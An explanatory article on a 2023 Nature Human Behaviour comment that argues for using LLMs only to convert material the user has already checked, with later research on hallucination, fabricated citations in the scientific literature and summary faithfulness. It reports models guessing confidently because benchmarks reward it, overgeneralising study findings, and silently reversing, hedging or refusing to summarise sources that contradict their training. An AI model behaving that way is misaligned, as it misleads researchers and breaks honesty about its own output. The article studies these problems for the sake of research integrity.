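# "To protect science, we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators": the 2023 comment by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell

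## Why do the authors warn against using chatbots as a source of knowledge?

*To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators* is a three-page comment by Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. All three worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Oxford's department for the social science of the internet. They argue that scientists should use a chatbot to change the form of material they have already checked, rather than ask it for facts.

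The Wellcome Trust, the Sloan Foundation, the UK Department of Health and Social Care and the Luminate Group funded the work through grants to the institute's Governance of Emerging Technologies programme and a project on auditing AI for trustworthiness. The authors state that the funders did not help prepare the manuscript or decide to publish it. Russell worked for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, during part of the writing, and declared that he did not contribute in that capacity. Amazon sells access to language models, so this interest would, if anything, favour a weaker warning than the one he signed.

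Developers train large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use them to answer questions and to write text or code. False content that a model presents as fact is usually called hallucination. In the press release for the comment, *Large Language Models pose risk to science with false answers* (2023), the authors distinguish hallucination from a related fault, in which a model repeats a falsehood from its training text.

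After this first stage of training, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. Developers then train a separate reward model to predict these preferences, and adjust the LLM so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

### How fluent text earns trust it has not earned

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that developers want chatbots to give answers people find useful. Sounding truthful is only part of that, alongside harmlessness, efficiency, profit and customer adoption, and nothing in the process ranks accuracy above these other goals. As a result, a chatbot will answer almost any prompt outside a few restricted topics, and its answers rarely come with any indication of how reliable they are.

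Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that neither stage of training guarantees that an LLM's answers are true. The training text contains true statements, false ones, opinions, jokes and fiction, and the model learns to predict all of it. The more often a string of words occurs in that text, the more likely the model is to produce it. The authors call this tendency "common token bias", a term from an earlier paper by Munn, Magee and Arora. They conclude that LLMs promote a "relativistic, consensus-based approach to truth". Many answers will still be correct as a by-product of this process, because much of what people often write is correct.

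RLHF helps with easy cases, where raters can mark down an obvious untruth. On hard questions, raters can judge only as far as their own knowledge reaches. Beyond that, they pick the answer that sounds most human or most useful, which makes them experts in rhetoric more than in the subject. Hiring specialists, such as qualified lawyers to rate legal answers, does not solve the problem, because expertise is partly subjective, the right answer often depends on context, and developers build randomness into the output to make it sound natural. The authors think such training can also do harm, because the model acquires a professional's confident manner without the grounding or responsibility that should come with it.

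Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell also argue that when people encounter language, they assume a speaker and infer understanding and intent. People treat skill with language as a sign of intelligence, so they tend to remember a chatbot's correct answers and overlook its failures. Mittelstadt said in the press release that people often trust these systems "like a human information source". Training adds to this trust because raters weed out the mistakes that anyone could spot. Users' occasional checks then find no errors, and users become more willing to accept claims that nobody has checked.

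This is why the authors worry less about blatant inventions than about small inaccuracies, oversimplifications and slanted answers in a confident tone, which can take in experts as well as laypeople. They had an example from their own desk. In October 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a summary of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and got a readable text which wrongly made explicit consent a requirement for processing personal data. Consent is one of several legal bases. A reader who did not already know that would have had no reason to stop. (The authors later named this sort of output "careless speech".)

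Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell's harshest conclusion is that LLMs "should be treated as inherently unscientific" for as long as they have no access to ground truth and cannot genuinely express uncertainty and confidence. "Inherently" is an odd word for something that better engineering could change, but the condition makes the claim testable.

The comment explains why errors go unnoticed but gives no error rate. The lack of a guarantee proves little by itself, since textbooks and colleagues come without one too. To decide whether to rely on a source, a researcher needs to know how often it is wrong and whether its errors come with any warning. The figures from 2023 were bad enough to justify alarm. Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of the citations it supplied and GPT-4 had invented 18%, as *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts.

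### A newer account of why models hallucinate

Parts of the argument describe how models were trained in 2023 better than how they are trained in 2026. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and code, so common phrasing and raters' taste are no longer the only things that shape a model's answers. Many chatbots also search the web and attach sources, which Mittelstadt and colleagues had urged developers to make the default.

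The best-known recent explanation of hallucination comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They show that a model would produce errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. Their proof compares two tasks, producing valid statements and merely recognising them. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and use the model itself as the judge, counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Then

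$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err with the subscript iiv (for "Is-It-Valid") is the share of test statements that it misjudges. V and E are the sets of valid and erroneous statements. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are off at the threshold, and ordinary training pushes it towards zero. With both terms small, the model's error rate when writing is roughly at least twice its error rate when judging statements.

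Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a particular birthday can only guess whether a date is right, and the bound on its error rate becomes very high. A companion result covers facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays do, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions after the first stage of training.

Mittelstadt and colleagues distrust repetition because popular falsehoods get repeated too. Kalai and colleagues accept that models copy errors from their training text, but point out that large models seldom err on facts that the text repeats often, such as Einstein's birthday. Errors are more likely on facts that the text rarely mentions, which probably include a great deal of specialised science, such as a result that one paper reported and few others mention. This strengthens the comment's warning to scientists,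 though for a different reason than the comment gives.

The word "inherently" is harder to defend. The bound applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training, and Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable after that, since a system that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They also cite studies in which RLHF and related methods reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. That is a better result than the comment's description of raters as judges of rhetoric would suggest. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* puts more weight on the opposite effect, that RLHF can penalise "I don't know" and reward a confident, well-formed reply. Both effects can occur, since a rater who recognises a popular myth may still prefer a firm answer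 on an unfamiliar subject.

Kalai and colleagues argue that later stages of training leave so much guessing in place because of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns a tenth of a point on average and abstaining earns zero, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores also tunes it to guess. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

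As a fix, they propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above 90%. Search reduces hallucinations but, in their view, does not remove the problem, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive.

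### Can current models signal doubt?

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, runs a benchmark of factual recall that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, including those it answered partly or not at all. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three frontier models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced it. GPT-5 on its high setting got 39% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, which means it gave about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions.

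Results a year later are much better. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that drops questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. On questions of this type at least, Gemini 4 Argon nearly always refrains from giving a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, so one half of the condition behind "inherently unscientific" no longer describes every model. That behaviour is what matters to a researcher who needs a warning, though the authors could reply that holding back is not "genuinely" expressing uncertainty.

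The risk of false answers depends a great deal on which model the researcher uses. The technology site The Decoder reported that, on an earlier version of the same test, Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than its predecessor did, and its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's leading score to how much it got right, not to a low hallucination rate. A model can therefore rank higher on such a test by answering more questions correctly while still making up answers to the rest.

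Results in medicine are less favorable, though they come from older models. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes tests in which researchers withheld clinical facts needed to answer a question and offered "insufficient information" as an answer. GPT-4o chose that option more often than the other models tested, but in only 38% of cases. Even the model with the best recall score on the Artificial Analysis test failed to answer about a third of the questions correctly. Relying on a current model's memory for facts is less risky than it was in 2023, but the risk is more uneven.

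### Counting the references that do not exist

While benchmarks test the models themselves, two audits from 2026 counted references in the scientific literature to papers that do not exist.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team searched for each cited title in two large bibliographic databases, used a language model to clean up or set aside entries that didn't match, and looked for the rest in Google Scholar.

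Some references had always failed such a check because of garbled formatting or obscure sources. The team therefore used the failure rate from before LLMs came into wide use as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinations, without labelling any single reference as one. The excess grew fastest from mid-2024. By August 2025 it stood at 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences and law. The team projected the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025 across the four collections.

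The method's weak point is its assumption that nothing else raised the failure rate after 2022. Zhao and colleagues have decent evidence that LLMs caused most of the rise. Fields whose abstracts show more linguistic signs of AI-assisted writing also have more phantom references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same relationship holds from paper to paper. Most of the affected papers contain only a few phantom references, scattered among genuine ones. This fits the comment's account of misplaced trust rather well, since it looks more like the work of many authors who accepted a list of suggestions without looking up every item than of a few fraudsters.

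Moderators and peer reviewers also missed most of the non-existent references. The team estimates that 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When the team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85% of the non-existent references remained after peer review.

The other audit is a research letter in *The Lancet*, *Fabricated citations*, by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. They covered 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), an automated system used each reference's identifier to retrieve the official record, then compared that record with the citation in the paper. If the two didn't match, the system searched four databases for the cited work, and references found in none of them counted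 as fabricated. The team put the system's precision, the share of flagged references that really were fabricated, at 91%.

They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. One paper in 2,828 contained at least one such reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. The University of Eastern Finland, where one of the letter's co-authors works, said in a statement that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

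Topaz and colleagues are cautious about what caused the rise in fabricated citations. The timing is consistent with LLMs, which spread in late 2022 and 2023 and would have begun to affect published papers in 2024. But they also list paper mills (businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and changes in which journals the archive indexes as possible causes. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the analysis could not distinguish between causes. Topaz told a Chinese reporter the same thing in *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (林, 2026), and added that the causes reinforce one another, since weak checking at journals lets through the output of both chatbots and paper mills.

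In the same interview, he explained how the project began. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary, and because he studies AI and knew about hallucination, he checked the references through several rounds of revision. A journal editor still found one that did not exist. His experience is a strong example of the comment's claim that experts are vulnerable too, though it is only one case.

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated citations in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* team found in more than three years of the archive's open-access papers. Much of the gap probably arises because the team's letter covered only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded more than a fifth of the total. A paper that nobody wrote will not normally have an identifier, so one would expect most fabrications to be among the excluded references. The team also estimated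 how many of its hits were false, but not how many fabrications it missed. Its count is therefore best read as a minimum, and the trend as its main finding. The larger estimate has better coverage but depends more on its baseline.

Neither audit supports the idea that models give false references whatever the prompt. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found fabrication only when the prompt asked for citations. The models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for them. This agrees with the comment's view that how people use a model determines the harm. However, keeping only the citations on which at least three models agreed raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%, which is harder to reconcile with the comment's distrust of consensus.

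The audits, however, count invented references, a kind of error that Mittelstadt and colleagues feared less. A database search can show whether a reference exists, but it won't catch the GDPR summary's mistake about consent or a real paper cited for a finding it doesn't contain. Zhao and colleagues themselves say such misused citations are more common than invented ones and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, made the same complaint about the *Lancet* letter in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). He called invented references "low-hanging fruit" and said the bigger problem was AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete.

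The audits give some indirect reason to take that problem seriously. An author who cites a nonexistent paper cannot have opened it, and there is little reason to think they opened the real papers in the same reference list.

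## What is zero-shot translation, and how does it differ from asking a question?

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose using LLMs for what they call zero-shot translation. The researcher gives the model material they have already checked and asks it to put the same information in another form, such as turning a list into a paragraph. The researcher therefore has to open the source before the model writes anything.

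The term comes from machine translation. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Melvin Johnson and colleagues trained a single model to translate between several languages. A model trained on Portuguese-English and English-Spanish sentence pairs could also translate Portuguese directly into Spanish. This is called "zero-shot" because the training data contained no Portuguese-Spanish pairs. The team could improve these translations by adding a small number of such pairs.

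Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell acknowledge that they are stretching the term. They use "translation" for any conversion of information from one form to another, and "zero-shot" to mean that the user picks the source and the target form, and that nobody trained the model for that particular task. The lack of training fits chatbots only loosely, since developers do train them to summarise and rewrite. The argument also doesn't depend on it, because the protection is supposed to come from the source that the user supplies, and a model trained on a task should, if anything, be safer to use for it.

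### Checking before and after

In Duboust's Euronews article *'Unreliable research assistant'*, Mittelstadt describes zero-shot translation more plainly as giving the model inputs that contain reliable information, "plus some request to do something with that data".

In practice, the user first chooses a source that they have checked themselves or taken from a reliable authority. They put it in the prompt and say how they want it converted. Then they compare the output with the source and look for anything the model has added.

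Zero-shot translation splits the question "is it true?" into two easier ones. The first is whether the source is accurate, which the user settles before involving the model. The second is whether the output is faithful to the source, which the user can check by reading the two side by side. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has only the answer. To check it, they must look up each claim separately, and they will probably look up only the claims that seem odd.

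A chatbot that searches the web before it answers falls somewhere between these cases. A careful user can open the source and compare it with the answer. But the system chose the source, and the user often sees it only after reading a confidently worded answer. For this to be translation in the comment's sense, the user would have to read and approve the pages first, then ask for an answer based only on them.

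### The GDPR example

The mistaken GDPR summary comes from the comment's comparison of two imaginary users, which uses real output from ChatGPT 3.5. User A asks only for a summary and gets the error about explicit consent. User B supplies a list of facts, including the legal bases for processing personal data, and asks the model to turn the list into a two-paragraph summary. The authors adapted the legal bases from guidance by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. User B's summary correctly presents consent as one of many legal bases.

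User A's answer was wrong, but close to the truth. Under the GDPR, explicit consent is one of the conditions that allow an organisation to handle especially sensitive data, such as health records. For ordinary personal data, an organisation can rely on a contract with the person, a legal duty or its own legitimate interests, among other grounds. Someone who half remembered the law might well find User A's answer familiar.

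The example is a good illustration but weak evidence. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell show one topic and one model, with one response to each prompt, although a chatbot's output is partly random. They quote only the sentences about consent, so a reader cannot tell whether the rest of User B's summary kept to the list. User B's prompt also contained the answer. If the list had covered only people's rights over their data, the model would have had to leave out the legal bases or supply them from memory, which had proved unreliable for User A.

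It is also odd that Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell describe User B's outcome as "accurate knowledge". User B had the list of facts before typing the prompt. If they vetted it properly, they already knew that consent was one basis among several, and the model only gave them a readable version to pass on. User A wanted to find something out. Someone in that position can't simply switch to User B's prompt, because they would first have to find and read the regulator's guidance, after which they might not need the chatbot.

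Mittelstadt and colleagues tell users to look for new information in the output, but they do not discuss omissions. If the model had shortened User B's list by keeping consent and dropping the other bases, it would have added nothing, but a reader would still have come away with User A's false belief. Users therefore also need to check what the model left out.

Even the vetted source needs checking. The regulator's guidance covers the UK's version of the GDPR, which the country kept after leaving the European Union. Using it in place of the EU version did no harm in 2023, because both gave the same legal bases. But either legislature can amend its own text, so a list vetted in October 2023 needs vetting again before reuse. If the list is outdated, the summary will be wrong even if the model converts it perfectly.

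### What the authors would use it for

The authors expect the method to be useful mainly for routine work. They argue that automating many tasks depends more on building infrastructure than on AI itself. Organisations build this infrastructure piecemeal, so a machine does one step well and people do the rest. They reformat data for the next system or combine the results of several systems by hand, which engineers call "data plumbing". Much of this work could already be automated, but the requirements keep changing, and writing a program for each change costs more than having someone do the job again.

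Laboratories have a lot of this work because they tend to buy equipment one machine at a time. When samples move between machines that are only nearly compatible, someone has to adapt both the samples and the data. One instrument might export a list with one measurement per line, while the analysis software expects a grid. Only the arrangement of the numbers has to change, so the task is almost purely translation.

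It is less clear that a person can check the result by reading it. The comparison that takes a minute for a two-paragraph summary becomes hopeless for ten thousand measurements, where one altered digit would be almost invisible. A more sensible approach is to have the model write a short program that does the conversion. The user can then read the program, test it on a small file with a known result, and run it on the rest without the model touching the numbers. The comment comes close to this when it describes a successful use of LLMs, translating short English instructions into simple Python code, where programmers examine the code and feed any errors back to the model. (In the accepted manuscript, the reference for that passage is Google's paper on translating between human languages, which is not about Python. It is probably a numbering slip, but it is also an example of a real paper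 cited for something it does not contain.)

The other uses Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell list are expanding bullet points into prose for reports, turning data into code that draws a particular graph, and rewriting text in simpler language for the public. Speaking to Euronews, Mittelstadt also mentioned curating data. He did not explain what he meant, but curation can involve deciding which data to keep, which goes beyond changing their form.

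### Does the input contain everything the output will assert?

The comment has no explicit rule for telling a translation from a question, but its examples suggest a workable one, which is to ask whether the input contains every fact that the output has to assert. The model always adds something of its own, such as grammar or the syntax of a programming language, and Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell accept that successful translation "relies on knowledge of the world". The problem arises when the model has to supply facts that the user wanted from the source.

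By this rule, some of the proposed uses are less safe than they look. Suppose a model is given the bullet points "patients took the drug" and "their blood pressure fell" to turn into prose. If it connects them by writing "the drug lowered their blood pressure", it has added a causal claim that was in neither. Rewriting in plain language carries a similar risk. A lay reader may need an explanation of a technical term that the original doesn't define, so the model has to supply a definition from its training. In shortening a sentence, it may also drop a qualifier such as "may" or "in mice". To catch these changes, a user has to compare the meaning of the output with that of the original, because a search for unfamiliar names and numbers would miss them.

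Mittelstadt and colleagues give a clear example of missing input. If a user asks for code that relies on an obscure library, meaning a little-used package of ready-made functions, an LLM will sometimes write plausible calls to functions that do not exist. Although the request looks like a translation from English into code, the user's English does not contain the names of the library's functions. The comment's remedy is to include the library's documentation in the prompt. This mistake is usually easy to notice, because the program stops with an error when it reaches a function that isn't there.

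A wrong reference does not automatically stop a paper from being published. On 6 July 2026, the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary, published in September 2025, about immune tissue in the membranes around the ageing brain. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, the journal had noticed citations that it could not verify. The two authors acknowledged using Microsoft Copilot to convert PubMed identifiers into formatted references without checking the results before submission. The commentary listed somewhat more than ten references, most of which did not appear in public databases. The authors had also used AI to make a figure, which broke a separate rule of the journal.

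Converting identifiers into references resembles the clerical work that the comment recommends giving to LLMs, but it requires information that the identifiers don't contain. A PubMed identifier is only a serial number in an index of biomedical literature. The title, author and journal can't be inferred from it, much like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' proof. A system can retrieve these details by looking up the number, as PubMed's own website does without a language model. Otherwise it has to guess, and the results suggest that Copilot mostly guessed.

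Earlier tests showed how poorly models connect papers with their identifying numbers. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* recounts an experiment by Bhattacharyya and colleagues in which ChatGPT 3.5 wrote short medical papers with 115 references in total. The model invented 47% of the references and got details wrong in another 46%, and 93% had an incorrect PubMed number. That model is long out of date, and the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 28 November even suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". If so, the most likely reasons are that systems now look references up or decline to guess. The identifier doesn't contain the paper's title, so the user still needs to know whether the system looked it up.

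The authors skipped the final comparison, but comparing the output with the input would not have prevented the retraction, because a formatted reference has nothing in common with an eight-digit number. They would have had to open each PubMed record, which they should have supplied as the source in the first place. Users can test for this problem before they start. If they could not check the output using only what they are about to paste into the prompt, they are asking the model a question, however clerical the task sounds.

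Formatting references can pass that test. If the user pastes in the full title, authors, journal and year and asks for a different citation style, the input contains everything needed for the output. *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine*, a review article, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help format its references. Its authors state that they then checked every reference the model had generated or reformatted against the original record, and that they did not use AI for the literature search or the interpretation of findings. This check, which the *PNAS* authors had not done, would have caught an invented reference whatever the prompt contained.

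In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper that also cited works that do not exist. The author, a high school student, had used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" without verifying them, according to the retraction notice quoted in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (July 2026). Asking a model to identify sources uses it as a knowledge source, which the comment opposes. Asking it for help understanding a paper could be translation, provided the user gives it the paper. The notice does not distinguish the two uses, and neither do many statements in which authors disclose that they used AI "to assist with references". Readers of such statements cannot tell whether the model was given the facts or had to produce them.

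### "Not a silver bullet", yet able to "ensure" truth

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell make two different claims about how reliable zero-shot translation is. When they introduce it, they warn that it is not "a silver bullet for truth in LLMs", because hallucinations still occur even when a task seems well defined. A few paragraphs later, after listing its uses, they write that "zero-shot translation can ensure LLMs tell the truth".

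These statements are compatible if the user, rather than the model, ensures accuracy. Just before the stronger claim, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell point out that the method lets the user scrutinise the input and confirm that the output is consistent with it. If the source is accurate and the output adds nothing, distorts nothing and leaves out nothing important, it follows almost by logic alone that the output is accurate too. But that guarantee depends on a person carrying out both checks without a mistake, and the model itself provides no more of a guarantee than before. The silver-bullet sentence is the better summary, and "ensure" in the stronger claim should probably have been "help".

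The stronger claim is also hard to reconcile with the comment's account of misplaced trust, since there is no obvious reason why supplying a source should stop users from growing complacent. A researcher who has checked twenty summaries against their sources and found no errors will be inclined to skim the twenty-first. How risky that is depends on how often a model departs from a source it has been given.

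## Does giving the model its source keep errors out?

Vetting a source checks whether it is accurate, but the model can still summarize it unfaithfully. Accuracy and faithfulness can even conflict. A model that corrects a mistake in its source without noting the change makes the summary more accurate but less faithful.

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how closely models keep to a text in the prompt. None set out to test the comment, and none had a user ask for the same information without supplying a source, so they can show how much error remains when the model has the source, but not how much error the source prevents.

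### Summaries that claim more than the study did

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for changes that widen a conclusion, such as dropping the words that limit a finding to certain people, moving a result from the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation.

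Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained this kind of broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of those abstracts contained one, first when the prompt only asked for a summary and then when it also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
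| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report overgeneralisation rates of 26% to 73% for ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, after subtracting the original 20. Overall, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, except with Claude. The researchers compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero helped a great deal, but many chat interfaces don't let users change it.

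One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. Its conclusion specified two weekly doses and a period of 26 weeks, and noted that the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's output described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It omitted the doses, the time limit, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added a claim of safety that was not in the original conclusion.

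The count also includes much milder changes. Where one abstract said that coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The present tense extends the claim beyond the people in the trial, but it would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes justified. They measured only whether summaries departed from their sources, so the 73% rate isn't the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor.

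People who summarise research also exaggerate, so the researchers compared some of the models with human experts, whose summaries of the same 100 medical articles had appeared in the journal digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if 40% of the expert summaries had contained a broad conclusion, the figure for the models would be about 76%, roughly twice as many. The experts were a demanding comparison because they write for other doctors and have less reason to hype a result than university press offices do.

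Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025, and all ten models have since been superseded. Most of the newer models in their sample overgeneralised more than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that RLHF is the cause, since human raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a cautious one. If they are right, the fault that Mittelstadt and colleagues found in chatbots as sources of knowledge also affects zero-shot translation, the use that Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend. The results for Claude suggest that developers can avoid this fault.

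### What happens when the source contradicts the model

Researchers often summarise a paper because its result is new, and a new result may conflict with what a model learned in training. To test how models summarise such documents, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, built 940 pairs of documents. Each document was about 264 words long and read like a report on a large study by several institutions. The documents in a pair differed only in their central claim, which either matched what the models had learned (the Earth orbits the Sun) or contradicted it (the Sun orbits the Earth). The team asked 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models, some from partway through training) to summarise each document in one sentence.

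A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The main measure, the FaithGap, is the difference between two percentages:

$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate}_{\text{confirming}} - \text{FaithRate}_{\text{opposing}}$$

A gap of zero would mean that a model reports sources equally faithfully whether or not it agrees with them. Every checkpoint had a positive gap, from 3.8 percentage points for a small open model trained without safety examples to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

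When the source's claim matched the model's beliefs, between 94.5% and 99.3% of summaries were faithful, depending on the checkpoint, which supports the comment's remedy. User B's list of legal bases is a source of this kind, and so is most of the routine material that Mittelstadt and colleagues have in mind. But the test is coarser than Peters and Chin-Yee's. It checks only whether the central claim survived, so a summary could pass even if it left out details such as the kind of qualifier that disappeared from the dulaglutide abstract.

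When the claim contradicted the model's beliefs, the share of faithful summaries fell to between 65.2% and 94.3%. Some summaries weakened the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims". Others inserted words such as "falsely", added a correction or described the document as satire, and sometimes the model refused to summarise it. The worst summaries reversed the claim without warning. One document stated that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o summarised it as a study that had found evidence against that claim, even though the prompt instructed it to report only what the document stated.

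The FaithGap counts all these failures equally, but they carry very different risks for a user. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures were refusals, which nobody could mistake for a summary. After preference training, the open model Tulu-3 70B had almost the same gap, 31.2 points, but it would be much less safe for a researcher than Claude because it reversed 47% of the opposing claims in the safety-related categories without saying so.

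The gap also varied by subject. It averaged 30.7 points on health misinformation, pseudoscience and stereotypes, 16.8 on plain facts and mathematics, and about zero on contested subjects. The contested subjects included 102 pairs on frontier science, such as whether brain activity fully explains consciousness and whether the multiverse is a scientific hypothesis. Models seem to report such claims as written because they don't lean strongly toward either answer.

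A surprising finding is therefore most at risk when it contradicts something the model treats as settled. One of the opposing documents falsely announces a proof that P equals NP, which would resolve a famous open question in computer science. If somebody did prove it, a model trained beforehand would have the same reason to reject an honest report of the proof as it has to reject the fake one.

Still, it is uncertain how far this result applies to real papers. The test documents assert their conclusions with hardly any data, whereas a real paper with an unexpected result gives its methods and numbers. Many of the opposing claims are conspiracy theories or slurs that a human assistant might also hesitate to repeat without comment. Zahraei and colleagues also tried 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. Seven models were unfaithful to between 37% and 46% of the posts,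 but mostly by hedging, and silent reversals almost disappeared.

The team used another language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, to judge the summaries. On a sample of 100, its rating of whether a summary was faithful matched the majority of five human annotators every time. That is reassuring, although the sample was small and came from one model's output.

The wording of the request made a large difference. Telling models to report only what the document stated raised GPT-4o's faithfulness to opposing sources from 78.6% to 96.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 66.7% to 75.5%, but lowered faithfulness for four of the fifteen models that the team tested this way. Overall, this instruction worked better than Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy. One possible reason is that "do not introduce any inaccuracies" can be read as a request to improve on the source, while an instruction to report only what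 the document states clearly asks for faithfulness. However, the two studies counted different errors, and neither tested this explanation.

In several larger models, asking for reasoning before the summary widened the gap in faithfulness between sources that matched the model's position and sources that opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to treat many of the documents as fabrications, and its faithfulness fell to 42.4% on matching sources and 10.3% on opposing ones. The near-perfect results on matching sources therefore hold for a simple request but not for every prompt.

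Zahraei and colleagues trace much of the problem to training on human preferences. In Tulu-3 70B, the gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points after direct preference optimisation, a method related to RLHF that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the team retrained a smaller version with the faithful summaries marked as preferred, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Developers can evidently reduce the problem, though the team did not check whether the retraining made the model less safe or less capable.

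The study does not cover the leading models of late 2026. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team queried in May. They also tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in a follow-up but got no usable output. Greater capability alone may not help, because larger models in the same family usually had larger gaps. In Llama 3.1, the gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion.

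### Rewriting clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell also recommend LLMs for rewriting technical text for the public. Williams (2026) tested a similar use in *Faithful by Design*. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised the records of 200 completed clinical trials for three audiences (healthcare providers, patients and insurers), producing 1,800 summaries. The prompts contained the trial record and instructions to use no other information and to acknowledge missing data.

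A single annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The models did worst on unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, which means at least 45% of the summaries received the lowest score on that aspect. The average was 2.29 for factual accuracy, which covered numerical results, and 2.73 for statistical claims.

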